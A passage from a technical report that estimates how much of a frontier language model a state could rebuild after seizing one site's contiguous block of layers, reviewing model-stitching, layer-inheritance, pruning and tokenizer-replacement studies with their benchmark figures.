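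The remedy matters less for late joins. When the join came after layer 18 of 24 (equivalent to layer 75 of the reference model), training on the task alone gave 68.6% with DINOv2 in front and 70.4% with SigLIP2 in front, compared with 72.0% and 70.4% with the remedy. When the join came after layer 6, where a middle site's first map would sit, training on the task alone gave 39.4% and 50.7%, compared with 59.8% and 53.8% with the remedy. The problem may be smaller in language models, because they get an error signal at every token instead of one label per image.

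### Joined language models and their parents

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined small and large models from the same family, which shared a tokenizer and training data. They used direct matching, with an added penalty when the maps in the two directions failed to undo each other. They thought training through the prediction loss would take more compute than necessary. For each pair, they chose a layer of the smaller model and matched it to the layer of the larger model whose vectors correlated best with its own. The table gives the loss on web text (lower is better).

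| Pair | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Larger first, then smaller | Smaller first, then larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 4.21 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.35 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 2.73 | 3.28 |

If the larger model stands for the seized one and the smaller for the donor, every joined model did worse than the donor alone. The GPT-2 pair with the smaller model in front came closest, nearly matching the donor. The Gemma models were joined about three quarters of the way through each, which is where the join for a last site would be. With the 2-billion-parameter model in front, the joined model had a perplexity of 26.6, compared with 12.4 for the 2-billion-parameter model alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the pair.

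Training on the prediction loss, as a last or middle site would have to, seems to work better. In *Generalization from Starvation*, Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024) trained linear maps this way between OPT models of 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters, between Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion, and between Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They cut both models in each pair at the same relative depth and found that joins worked over a range of depths, with a loss only slightly above the two originals' average. Mistral and Llama, which come from different developers, produced coherent sentences about planning a school event when joined at 60% depth. A Pythia pair joined at 20% depth was fluent but wrong, stating that functional MRI produces images of the heart.

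Depth mattered more when Baek and colleagues cut the two models at different places. The embedding was extremely hard to join to any other part of a model. Middle layers joined reasonably well to most parts, but less well to layers near the end. However, Baek and colleagues compare joined models with the average of the two originals, and a joined model can come close to that average while performing no better than the worse original.

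In September 2026, Kotama and colleagues tested a more distant pair by joining Tulu-Pythia-6.9b, a transformer, to RWKV-4-Raven-7B, a recurrent model, which carries a fixed-size summary of earlier text instead of looking back at every token. They picked the pair to make joining easy, since both models have 32 layers, a width of 4,096, the same tokenizer and the same base training text. The map was a small neural network with 268.5 million parameters. They joined the models after 5, 9, 17 or 25 layers, in both directions, and tested them on multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Easy and SciQ.

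Pythia was the stronger parent on these questions, with 65.3% on ARC-Easy and 81.0% on SciQ, and RWKV scored 61.8% and 67.0%. All 16 results for joined models were significantly below Pythia's. Treating Pythia as the seized model and RWKV as the donor gives rough counterparts of two of the sites:

| Arrangement | ARC-Easy (%) | SciQ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV alone (the donor) | 61.8 | 67.0 |
| First 9 layers of Pythia, then 23 of RWKV (like a first site) | 57.3 | 64.6 |
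| First 25 layers of RWKV, then 7 of Pythia (like a last site) | 47.0 | 51.1 |

The first-site arrangement did slightly worse than the donor, though the difference on SciQ could be due to chance. The last-site arrangement did much worse. Only one joined model significantly beat RWKV. It scored 70.9% on SciQ, but it used 27 of Pythia's 32 layers, far more than one site would hold. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers scored the answers by total instead of average likelihood.

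A joined model's score can be misleading unless the donor model is also tested alone. The first five layers of Pythia scored 26.8% on ARC-Easy when connected directly to Pythia's output head, which is close to guessing. The same layers scored 62.2% when followed by 27 layers of RWKV. But RWKV scores 61.8% without Pythia's layers, so nearly all of the improvement came from the donor.

The same joined model had a perplexity of 45.0 on Wikipedia text, compared with 11.3 for RWKV and 16.2 for Pythia. This was partly because the training set was narrow, with about 232,000 tokens, all from instructions and their answers. A linear map fitted to Wikipedia text lowered perplexity to 21.7. A state with trillions of tokens would avoid this mistake, though 21.7 is still nearly twice RWKV's figure.

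Another disadvantage of the last site is that the joined model begins with the weaker network. Gorbett and Jana kept all the layers of one model and borrowed only the output head of another. On 100 questions from MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% alone and 68% through the head of Llama 3 8B. Llama scored 58% alone and 48% through Qwen's head. The model that processed the text first limited the accuracy, and a better model's output head didn't raise it. When Gorbett and Jana mapped between middle layers instead, accuracy fell to 0%. But they appear to have sent the mapped vectors straight to the output head without running the second model's remaining layers, so this doesn't show that joins in the middle fail.

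Image models provide the best evidence that a joined model can outperform both its parents. Mai and colleagues' late joins between DINOv2 and SigLIP2 scored 71.8% and 72.2% on the satellite photographs, while the parents scored 69.9% and 68.9% with the same kind of trained map inserted into each. The extra trained weights therefore can't explain the whole improvement. However, DINOv2 learned from images alone and SigLIP2 from images with text, so each could supply something the other lacked. Two language models trained on similar web text probably complement each other less, and none of the joined language models above beat its stronger parent.

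### Differences in tokenizer, width and depth

The donor will rarely match the seized model as closely as RWKV matches Pythia. Different tokenizers probably cause the most trouble, because they split the same text in different places. If one keeps "unbelievable" whole and the other splits it into three, the two models produce different numbers of vectors, and direct matching has no obvious pairs to fit. Gorbett and Jana pair each token with the other model's token that ends at the same character or the next one after it. Baek and colleagues train on predictions, splitting the following text with the second model's tokenizer and using the first token as the correct answer. With either method, the second model's layers still have to work with pieces of text they did not see in training.

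Across 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, Gorbett and Jana found a correlation of 0.898 between how well the joined model wrote and the share of tokens that matched. The good pairs matched on at least 67% of tokens, and the failures on at most 24%. Gorbett and Jana fitted those maps by direct matching at the output end, where the vocabulary matters most. The coherent sentences from Mistral and Llama suggest that training on predictions works better when fewer tokens match. A site holding the middle layers could use the donor's tokenizer for both input and output, but its layers would still receive text split into tokens differently from the text they were trained on.

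P can be rectangular, so the two models can differ in width, but some information may not fit. DeepSeek-V3's residual stream is 7,168 numbers wide. If it fed into the reference model, its vectors could vary in at most 7,168 of the 18,000 or so dimensions that the held layers take as input. In the other direction, the map would have to compress 18,000 dimensions into 7,168. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of this compression by mapping the larger model's vectors into the smaller model's space and straight back, without running any of the smaller model's layers. The larger model's loss rose by 1.4% for GPT-2, 4.7% for Pythia and 13% for Gemma. Mapping the smaller model's vectors into the larger model's space and back raised the smaller model's loss by less than 1%.

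The depth at which the models are joined matters least, since the state can try several joins and keep the best. Baek and colleagues connected the first 16 layers of one Pythia model to the third and later layers of another. Kotama and colleagues fitted linear maps between every layer of RWKV and every layer of Pythia, and layers with the same number matched hardly better than other pairs.

Some recent donor models might not have a single residual stream to join. In Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, each layer draws selectively on the outputs of earlier blocks of layers instead of reading one running sum. If the state replaced the early part of such a model, it would have to supply a substitute for each of those earlier outputs. No published stitching experiment covers this design.

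A donor with the same origin as the seized model would avoid nearly all of these problems. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes joining the original version of a model to a version further trained to follow instructions. The residual stream passed between them unchanged, without a map, and the joined models' judgements generally held up, although some did worse than both parents. If a joint project started from an open-weight model, or published an early version of its own model, a state could use that as the donor. Otherwise the state would have to fit a map, which the project could make harder by transforming the vectors at its site boundaries.

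### How good the donor already is

The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on 3 December 2026, using an index that puts models of different dates on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A publicly available closed model had first matched Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The true gap may be larger, since companies may reach these scores with private models first.

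Other measures give somewhat longer lags:

- Epoch AI calculated an average of four months between January and May 2026, on an index of general capability. The gap in scores was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
- On cyber tasks, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, where closed models had stood six to seven months before. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American government testing institutes, likewise found Kimi K3 significantly below the latest frontier models in preliminary cyber tests.
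- On a visual test about assembling furniture, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months.
- *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot train for.

The lag may also be longer in pre-training, the long first phase of training on ordinary text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the model was about six months behind overall and further behind in pre-training. That phase matters most here because a seized block would contain its results, so the block might add more than test scores suggest.

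If the seized model is level with the public frontier, the state can use the donor alone, without any training, and be between three and ten months behind. Adding the held block can close at most that gap, and even a small loss of performance at the join would cancel the gain. If the project is some months behind the frontier, as one run by a group of middle-sized countries might be, the best donor may already equal its model, and the state would gain nothing by joining the held block to the donor.

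The held layers would be most valuable if the project were well ahead of every published model, because the donor would then lack more of what they can do. But the donor would also be weaker relative to the project's model, and in Chen and colleagues' experiments the weaker model limited the result. The state could instead use the donor's layers as starting weights for longer training, although anyone could start from the same donor without seizing a site.

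## Training the missing layers around the held ones

If no donor is good enough, the state has to train new layers. It puts the held block in its original position, fills the other positions with layers of its own, and trains them on ordinary text until the whole stack predicts as well as the original model did. With enough text this should work, but so would training from scratch, so the held block is useful only if it reduces the amount of training needed.

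The block could reduce the compute needed to train on each token or the number of tokens needed. The saving per token is small and can be calculated with simple arithmetic. The saving in tokens has to be measured in experiments, and researchers ran the relevant ones for other purposes, such as recovering from lost machines or making models smaller.

### What each token costs

Of the 6 operations that training takes per parameter and token, 2 go on working out how the layer's own weights should change. Freezing the layer saves these. Whether it also saves the 2 for passing a gradient back depends on what comes earlier in the stack. If the state is training any layer before the frozen one, the gradient must go through the frozen layer to get there, and the frozen layer costs 4 operations per parameter. If everything before it is frozen too, the backward pass can stop early, and the cost falls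 to 2. This gives

operations per token = 6 × N_trained + 4 × N_crossed + 2 × N_forward.

N_trained is the number of parameters in training, N_crossed the number of frozen parameters that gradients pass through, and N_forward the number of frozen parameters that only take part in the forward pass. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, use the first and last terms to cost a model that sends gradients through only some of its computation. For the reference model, with one frozen block of 100 billion parameters and 300 billion new ones, the formula gives:

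| Held site | New layers | Held layers | Operations per token | Share of full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300 billion × 6 | 100 billion × 2 | 2.0 × 10¹² | 83% |
| Middle or last | 300 billion × 6 | 100 billion × 4 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 92% |
| None | 400 billion × 6 | – | 2.4 × 10¹² | 100% |

At the first site, the state already has everything before layer 26, so no gradient has to pass through the held layers. At the middle site, 25 new layers come before the held ones, and at the last site, a new embedding and 75 new layers do.

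Freezing the held layers saves at most 17% of the training compute per token. Even if those layers took no compute to run, the 75 new ones would still take 75% of the compute of full training.

The rebuild ratio is the share in the last column multiplied by the fraction of the original 15 trillion tokens that the new layers need. To lower the ratio to 0.1 at the first site, the state would have to finish training within 1.8 trillion tokens. Building fewer layers would also lower the ratio. With 25 new layers instead of 75, a first site would need only a third of the compute per token of full training.

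### Starting from neighbouring layers

New layers need starting weights, which are usually random numbers. The state could also copy layers from the held block or take them from a donor. If it held trained layers on both sides of a gap, it could average them to get starting weights for the missing layers.

*All is Not Lost* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) compares random, copied and averaged starting weights for a different problem, training models on rented machines that can disappear at short notice. If every machine in one pipeline stage disappears at once, that stage's weights are lost. The usual remedy is to save the whole model regularly and return to the latest copy, which loses all the training since then. The paper's method, CheckFree, fills the lost stage from the stages on either side and continues training, so it needs no saved copies.

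In a trial with 500 million parameters, random weights were the worst start. Copying the previous stage was much better, and averaging the two neighbours was better still. The best start was a weighted average:

W_i = (ω_{i−1} W_{i−1} + ω_{i+1} W_{i+1}) / (ω_{i−1} + ω_{i+1}), with ω = ‖∇W‖².

W_i stands for the weights of the lost stage, and each ω is the squared size of a neighbour's most recent gradient. If ω is 3 for the earlier neighbour and 1 for the later one, a weight that is 0.2 in the earlier stage and 0.6 in the later stage starts at (3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.6) / 4 = 0.3 in the new stage. The reasoning is that a stage with a large gradient still has much to learn, so the new stage can take over part of its work. CheckFree also raises the new stage's learning rate by 10%.

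This formula needs two neighbours, so it can't restore the first or last stage, and copying the only neighbour there does serious harm. A variant, CheckFree+, prepares for such losses during training by swapping the first two stages with each other, and likewise the last two, for half of the text. The stages next to the ends thus partly learn what the end stages do, and can replace them if they are lost. The machines also keep spare copies of the embedding and output head.

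Blagoev and colleagues trained the 500-million-parameter model, with 24 layers in six stages, until its loss reached 2.85. They compared their methods with saved copies and with redundant computation, in which each stage also runs the next stage's forward pass and no weights are ever lost. CheckFree was 12% faster than redundant computation when stages failed at the lowest of three rates, because each of its steps took 91 seconds instead of 151. But a state pays for computation, so the number of training steps matters more than the hours. Dividing the reported hours by the time per step gives these approximate numbers:

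| Method | Steps at 5% failures per hour | At 10% | At 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant computation (nothing lost) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| CheckFree+ | 14,000 | 14,500 | 18,000 |
| CheckFree | 14,500 | 16,000 | 22,000 |
| Return to a saved copy | 22,000 | 24,500 | 24,800 |

CheckFree needed 45% more text at the lowest failure rate and more than twice as much at the highest. The runs lasted hundreds of hours, so these figures include the effects of many separate failures.

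For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Blagoev and colleagues used only the highest failure rate and stopped training after 30,000 steps, before it had converged. Perplexity on web text was 16.07 without failures, 17.07 with CheckFree+ and 17.59 with CheckFree. On books, it was 13.32, 13.46 and 14.58, respectively.

Recovery after a seizure is much harder than in these experiments, where one stage in six vanished at a time and the rest of the model stayed intact and kept training with the replacement. CheckFree can't recover consecutive stages that fail together, because each missing stage then lacks a trained neighbor on at least one side. A state that holds one site in four has the same problem, so it can only copy layers from the block it holds.

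### Growing a deep model from a few layers

Researchers have shown through layer stacking that copied layers can be a good starting point for training. They train a shallow model, deepen it by copying its layers, and then train the deeper model. Blagoev and colleagues cite 2024 work by Du and others in which copied layers did better than randomly initialized ones, and the grown model outperformed one trained at full depth from the start. They also cite a study in which adding the copies in the middle of the stack improved reasoning. However, ordinary stacking starts with a shallow model that can already predict text on its own, unlike a seized block.

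Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested a closer match in *When Attention Collapses*. They trained a 36-layer GPT-2 Large and took its first nine layers, the same share that a first site holds. They used these layers twice to form an 18-layer model, which they then trained in full. They call this hybrid stacking and compare it with their own method, Inheritune, which starts the smaller model from the parent's early layers without repeating any. They also applied both methods to the 48-layer GPT-2 XLarge. The table gives the loss on web text.

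| Model | Training steps | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XLarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent at full depth | 100,000 | 2.85 | 2.65 |
| Half depth, random start | 100,000 | 2.97 | 2.69 |
| Half depth, random start | 200,000 | 2.84 | 2.62 |
| Half depth, first quarter of parent used twice | 100,000 | 2.89 | 2.64 |
| Half depth, first half of parent (Inheritune) | 100,000 | 2.80 | 2.64 |

Starting from the first quarter of GPT-2 XLarge was enough to match the parent in the same number of steps, at half the compute per step. But half-depth models that started from random weights also did nearly as well as their parents, and slightly better when given twice as many steps, which made the total compute equal. These parents were deeper than they needed to be for about 13 billion tokens of training, so they were easy to match. A frontier developer would be unlikely to waste half of its layers this way.

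Comparison with a random start at the same depth better measures the value of the inherited layers. Interpolating between the two random runs suggests that a random start would need about 150,000 to 165,000 steps to match the doubled first quarter, so the inherited layers saved roughly 35% to 40% of the steps. Inheritune saved slightly more than half of the steps for GPT-2 Large and somewhat less than half for GPT-2 XLarge.

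Sanyal and colleagues also report that Inheritune halves the training steps for GPT-2 Medium. That result took three rounds of 100,000 steps each, as they enlarged the model from 12 layers to 14 and then 16. The model from the final round compares well with a randomly initialized one trained for 200,000 steps, but the three rounds together used more computation than those 200,000 steps.

Inheritune differs from a seizure because the smaller model inherits half or more of the parent's layers, has no gaps to fill, and keeps both the embedding and the output head. All its layers also continue training. The experiment with the doubled first quarter is the more realistic guide for a state at the first site, although both experiments used models hundreds of times smaller than the reference model.

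### Which layers are worth inheriting

Inheritune keeps the early layers because attention in the later layers of GPT-2 often contributes little. Normally, each position draws on a different mix of earlier positions. In a collapsed layer, nearly every position attends to the same one, usually the first token, so attention adds almost the same information everywhere. The researchers detected this by counting how many independent patterns they needed to describe 90% of each attention matrix. Each layer's attention is divided into parallel units called heads, and in 22 of the last 24 layers of GPT-2 XLarge, one pattern was enough for every head.

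To test whether collapsed layers are useful to another model, researchers divided a trained 12-layer GPT-2 into three contiguous blocks. They used each block to initialize a four-layer model, which they then trained for 100,000 steps.

| Starting weights | Average number of attention patterns | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 to 4 | 8.40 | 3.22 |
| Layers 5 to 8 | 9.48 | 3.19 |
| Layers 9 to 12 | 1.22 | 3.23 |
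| Random | – | 3.25 |

Sanyal and colleagues reasonably conclude that layers 9 to 12 helped no more than random weights. But layers 1 to 4 scored only 0.01 better than layers 9 to 12, and even the best start scored only 0.06 better than random. After so much training, the choice of starting weights hardly mattered in such a small model. The middle block did best, which is mildly encouraging for a state that holds middle layers, although every block here connected directly to the embedding and output head, with no new layers around it.

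Another of their experiments is closer to seizing a last site. They took a trained 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, kept layers 16 to 24 and gave all the earlier layers random weights. They then trained the whole model and compared it with one trained entirely from scratch on the same data. The model with inherited layers did significantly worse. If that holds for larger models, a state that seized a last site should discard its block and train from scratch. The block in this test was more than a quarter of the model, so small size does not explain the failure.

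GPT-2 may be an unusually bad case, though. In Llama 3 8B, about half of the 1,024 attention heads had collapsed, but they were spread over many layers, and possibly no layer had collapsed entirely. In OLMo 1B, 58% of heads had collapsed, and in Falcon 7B about 75%. The site holding a modern model's last layers might therefore have more useful layers than GPT-2's, but none of these experiments tested such layers as a starting point for training.

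An older study, *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (Tamkin, Singh and colleagues, 2020), supports the ranking of early over late layers. It used BERT, a 12-layer model that reads a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next token. The researchers kept a block of three consecutive layers, gave the other nine random weights, and trained the whole model on a small classification task. Early blocks generally helped most. When the task was to judge whether a sentence answers a question, almost all the benefit came from the first four layers, while middle layers gave an extra boost on sentiment and grammar tasks.

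Tamkin and colleagues also kept all 12 of BERT's trained layers but shuffled them, and the model then did little better than one with random layers. This suggests that a layer's training is useful mainly in combination with the layers around it. Stacking works despite putting copied layers in positions they were never trained for, but it usually copies whole runs of layers in order and gives them billions of tokens to adjust. The shuffling test used only 5,000 examples. In a related test with up to 50,000 examples, more data reduced the model's dependence on its inherited middle and later layers. For a state training on trillions of tokens, the held block would matter much less. BERT also kept its original word embeddings in all these tests, which a site holding only the middle or last layers would not have.

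### Catching up with an inherited start

McLeish and colleagues ran the largest test of building a model from part of another. They wanted to convert ordinary models into ones that run some layers repeatedly, so that the model can do more computation without more weights. They kept half of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, using early layers for an opening section and later layers for the repeated and closing sections, and dropped the layers in between. They then trained the result on about 120 billion tokens of educational web text, with an average of 32 passes through the repeated section. For comparison, they trained a model of the same shape from random weights.

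The inherited start had a higher loss than the random start at first, but its loss soon became lower and stayed lower. The gap was still narrowing when training stopped. The researchers extended the two loss curves as straight lines on logarithmic axes and estimated that the curves would meet at about 950 billion tokens. They consider this an underestimate because the curves were still bending.

This result compares two new models with each other, neither of which had reached the level of Llama-3.2-1B. It is not an estimate of how much training the inherited layers replaced. The table gives accuracy in percent after 120 billion tokens, along with the parent's scores.

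| Test | Random start | Inherited start | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 56.1 | 60.4 | 61.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 29.5 | 35.0 | 36.9 |
| HellaSwag | 48.3 | 55.6 | 64.2 |
| WinoGrande | 54.3 | 56.1 | 60.9 |
| MMLU | 25.0 | 25.3 | 38.6 |
| PIQA | 68.9 | 72.9 | 74.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 36.8 | 38.6 | 37.2 |

The model that inherited half of its parent's layers scored below the parent on six of the seven tests. After training on 120 billion tokens, it still scored at chance level on MMLU, so it had recovered none of the parent's measurable advantage on school and university subjects.

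What matters most to a state is how many tokens the inherited start would need to reach the parent's level, shown in the last column. If it needed 300 billion, the inherited layers would still have a clear lead and would have saved a good deal of training. They would have saved nothing if it needed more tokens than the point where the curves meet, because a random start would get there just as soon. The run stopped too early to show which is the case. The parent's level may be a long way off, since Meta trained Llama-3.2-1B on 9 trillion tokens, starting from a pruned larger model and using the predictions of two larger models as targets.

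The task was easier than rebuilding a seized model in some respects, because the researchers had layers from both ends of the model and chose them after a small search, whereas a site holds one unbroken block. It was harder in other respects because the new model had only half as many distinct layers as its parent and had to learn to use them repeatedly. Training sent gradients through only the last eight of 32 passes, but by the formula that McLeish and colleagues use, each token still took about four times as much compute as it would in ordinary training of all 16 layers.

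The model recovered much faster when the researchers removed less of it. They dropped six inner layers from TinyLlama, a 22-layer model trained on 3 trillion tokens, and kept 73% of the parameters outside the embedding and output head. They trained the remainder on 26 billion tokens of web text, then on 26 billion tokens of mixed web text, instructions and mathematics. With 32 passes through the repeated section, the shortened model scored 37.7% on ARC-Challenge and 44.8% on MMLU, compared with 36.5% and 44.4% for the uncut model after the same training. Without the initial web text, the shortened model scored only 32.7% on ARC-Challenge, so it seems best to begin the repair with data similar to the original training data. A state could begin with ordinary web text, but it would be missing three quarters of the layers instead of about a quarter.

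### Replacing a lost embedding or output head

Every seized block lacks the embedding, the output head or both. These tables are a small part of a large model's weights, but studies of changing a model's tokenizer suggest that the difficulty of replacing them depends on whether the old ones are still available.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *ReTok*, gave three models a new tokenizer, froze all their layers, and trained only a new embedding and output head. Average scores over nine tests hardly changed:

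| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Aquila2-7B | 39.2 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.1 | 55.4 |

But Gu and colleagues built the new tables from the old ones. If a token existed in the old vocabulary, they copied its row. If it was new, they split it with the old tokenizer and averaged the rows of its pieces. When they started the tables for Llama 3 8B from random numbers instead, the loss fell more slowly and remained higher. A state with a middle site has no rows to copy, and it also lacks the complete set of layers that both versions of this experiment had.

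Dagan, Synnaeve and Rozière (2024), in *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation*, measured how much the old tables matter. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, changed its tokenizer, and trained all its weights on another 500 billion tokens, mostly of code. When they derived the new tables from the old ones, the model recovered within about 50 billion tokens and then matched a model that had kept its tokenizer. They also tried training without deriving the new tables from the old ones. The table gives the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt.

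| Start before the 500 billion tokens | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | 17.8 | 25.2 |
| Trained layers, new tables not derived from the old | 18.4 | 25.0 |
| Trained layers, new tables derived from the old | 20.5 | 27.2 |

Without the old tables, a complete set of trained layers was hardly better than random weights. It helped somewhat more on HumanEval when the model had 100 attempts at each problem, with 58.6% solved against 54.6%, but not on MBPP. The loss seems to come from breaking the connection between the tables and the layers, not from training on 500 billion tokens of code, because the model with derived tables kept its lead over the same period.

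A middle site has the most to rebuild because it loses both the embedding and the output head, along with three quarters of the layers. A first site keeps the embedding, so its layers still receive the vectors they were trained on, and it needs only the new layers and an output head after them. A last site keeps the output head, but the input to its block has to come from layers that do not exist yet.

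The result is also relevant to layers taken from a donor model. Next to a held block, donor layers would receive vectors encoded in an unfamiliar way, much as the trained layers did when their tables were new. The state could start with a stitching map, which would serve the same purpose as the derived tables in the change of tokenizer, and then train everything. None of these experiments fills a gap with another model's layers, so how long donor layers would take to adapt is unknown.

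Width is another obstacle, because a donor layer fits directly only if its residual stream is as wide as the held block's. Changing the width of trained layers seems to lose much of the benefit of their training. Sanyal and colleagues halved the width of GPT-2 Large but kept all 36 layers, and after 100,000 training steps the model reached a loss of 3.06. A full-width, 18-layer model that started from random weights did better, at 2.97, although it also had about twice as many weights in its layers.

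### Freezing the held block or training it too

Training the held layers as well would raise compute per token by only 20% at the first site and 9% at the others, so the state can decide whether to freeze them based on quality alone.

It makes sense to freeze the held layers at first, because new layers with random weights produce meaningless output and large errors, and the resulting gradients could damage the held layers before the new ones become useful. Gu and colleagues freeze the layers of their models to avoid this kind of forgetting. Such damage may also explain part of the poor result that Dagan and colleagues got without the old tables, since they trained all the weights from the first step.

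Later in training, freezing the held block becomes a constraint. The new layers must adapt to the block exactly as it is, and if it sits in the middle or at the end of the model, the new layers before it get their whole training signal through it. Stitched image models did badly when many frozen layers lay between the trained map and the output. One compromise is to freeze the block until the loss levels off and then train everything. Gu and colleagues recommend this and expect further improvement from it, but report no results for the second phase. Dagan and colleagues found that training only the embedding and output head did no better than training the whole model. The experiments with CheckFree, Inheritune and repeated layers all let the inherited weights change.

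A first site that froze its block for half of the run would use, on average, 92% as much compute per token as full training. The compromise adds almost no compute, so a sensible state would use it.

Later training may not rescue layers whose attention has collapsed. Sanyal and colleagues prove that if every position gives at least 1 − ε of its attention to the same position, the gradient reaching the attention scores is at most 2ε times the gradient at the attention weights. With ε at 0.01, at most 2% of the gradient gets through. Such a head changes very slowly even when it isn't frozen, so the state would do better to give it new random weights.

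None of these studies freezes a single contiguous block, trains new layers around it, and then unfreezes it. The savings they report from inherited layers, between about a third and a half of the training steps, come from models that kept their early layers and trained all their weights. Even an attacker with every stage of a model may save less than that if the stages don't match, since Long and colleagues put the training needed to fine-tune mismatched stages at 60% of full training.

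## Testing whether lost abilities have returned

Most experiments with inherited layers evaluate a model by its loss or by multiple-choice tests. Sanyal and colleagues compared loss curves for Inheritune, and McLeish and colleagues used seven tests, all multiple choice. *Small LLMs* (2026), which halves Llama 3.1 8B by narrowing its layers, reports loss and eight tests in which the model picks from given answers. A model can do well on all of these measures and still fail at mathematics, programming and factual questions. If restoring those abilities takes more training, the rebuild ratio is higher than the loss suggests.

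### Why loss and multiple-choice scores recover first

Most tokens are easy to predict, so a low average loss can hide errors on the few that matter most. Suppose a worked solution is 200 tokens long and ten of them are the results of calculations. If damage lowers the model's probability of getting each result right from 98% to 90%, the average loss rises by only about 0.004, but the chance of getting all ten right falls from 82% to 35%.

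Multiple-choice tests usually compare the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options, so the model never has to write an answer. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, scored the same MMLU questions in different ways while removing one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. When they compared option probabilities, only removing the earliest layers lowered scores by much. When the models had to write out their answers, removing middle or late layers lowered scores too.

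Models also rely on the answer options themselves. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option in a set of science questions with "none of the above", which then became the right answer. Accuracy fell sharply in all six models. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option made little difference.

### Recovery after losing a quarter of the layers

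Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of what returns after layers are lost, reported in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They removed about 25% of the layers from four models trained to follow instructions: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They chose the layers by Block Influence, by taking the deepest ones, or by repeatedly removing the layer whose loss least reduced performance on a benchmark.

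To repair a pruned model, the researchers had the intact model answer about 50,000 or 90,000 prompts, then trained the pruned model on those answers with QLoRA, on a single processor. For comparison, they also trained the pruned model on the public answers supplied with the prompts. They then gave the models seven multiple-choice tests and four that require written answers: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), HumanEval+ and MBPP+ (programming), and XSUM (summaries).

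The table gives the average percentage of its original score that each model kept after training on the larger set of prompts. For each model, it uses the choice of layers that best preserved written answers.

| Model | Multiple choice, public answers | Multiple choice, intact model's answers | Written, public answers | Written, intact model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 82.9 | 85.9 | 28.5 | 45.5 |
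| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.8 | 90.3 | 32.2 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.8 | 79.9 | 44.9 | 52.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.5 | 85.0 | 32.2 | 47.9 |

Recovery varied widely among the tests that make up the averages. After training on the intact model's answers, Llama slightly exceeded its original score on WinoGrande, a multiple-choice test of common sense, but reached 76% of its original score on GSM8K and only 39% on MBPP+.

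Part of the gap between the two kinds of test comes from the scoring, because guessing earns points only on multiple choice. One version of Qwen answered 40.4% of MMLU questions correctly, which was 54.5% of its original score. Guessing would score 25%, so this version kept less than a third of the original's advantage over guessing.

A state has no intact model to write the answers, so the columns for public answers better match its situation. On GSM8K, Llama kept 47% of its score when trained on public answers and 76% when trained on the intact model's answers. Companies that sell pruned models also use the intact model to train them. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of small models that learned from the larger model they were cut from. The state could have an open-weight model write the answers instead, but that would teach the open-weight model's abilities, which the state already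 has.

Shrestha and colleagues also trained all the weights on problems of the same kind as the test. They used the intact models to generate eight solutions to every GSM8K training problem, trained the pruned models on these solutions, and then ran the GSM8K test. Qwen's score rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% for the intact model. Llama's rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3%, and Mistral's reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

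The pruned models can score higher than this. With layers chosen in the same way, training on the broader set of prompts raised Llama's score to 60.1% and Mistral's to 18.2%, so varied training seems to repair more than practice on one kind of problem. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K then raised Mistral's score to 28.5%, though it fell when training went on too long.

### Losing arithmetic and bracket matching

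To find out what had gone wrong, Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Removing particular layers sharply lowered scores for mathematics and programming, while summaries mostly stayed about as good. Models pruned near several of these layers still wrote fluently. In one example, a pruned model set up a problem about eggs correctly but then calculated that 32 × 6 = 364.

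A separate arithmetic test used 200 sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, each with a one-digit answer, and checked only the first token of the model's output. Removing layers near the middle of Llama substantially reduced accuracy. The model had therefore become worse at arithmetic itself, as well as at writing long solutions.

For programming, the researchers ran the code and sorted the errors by type. Without layer 23, Qwen made many more bracket errors, such as opening with a square bracket and closing with a round one. Mismatched brackets stop a program from running even if the idea behind it is good.

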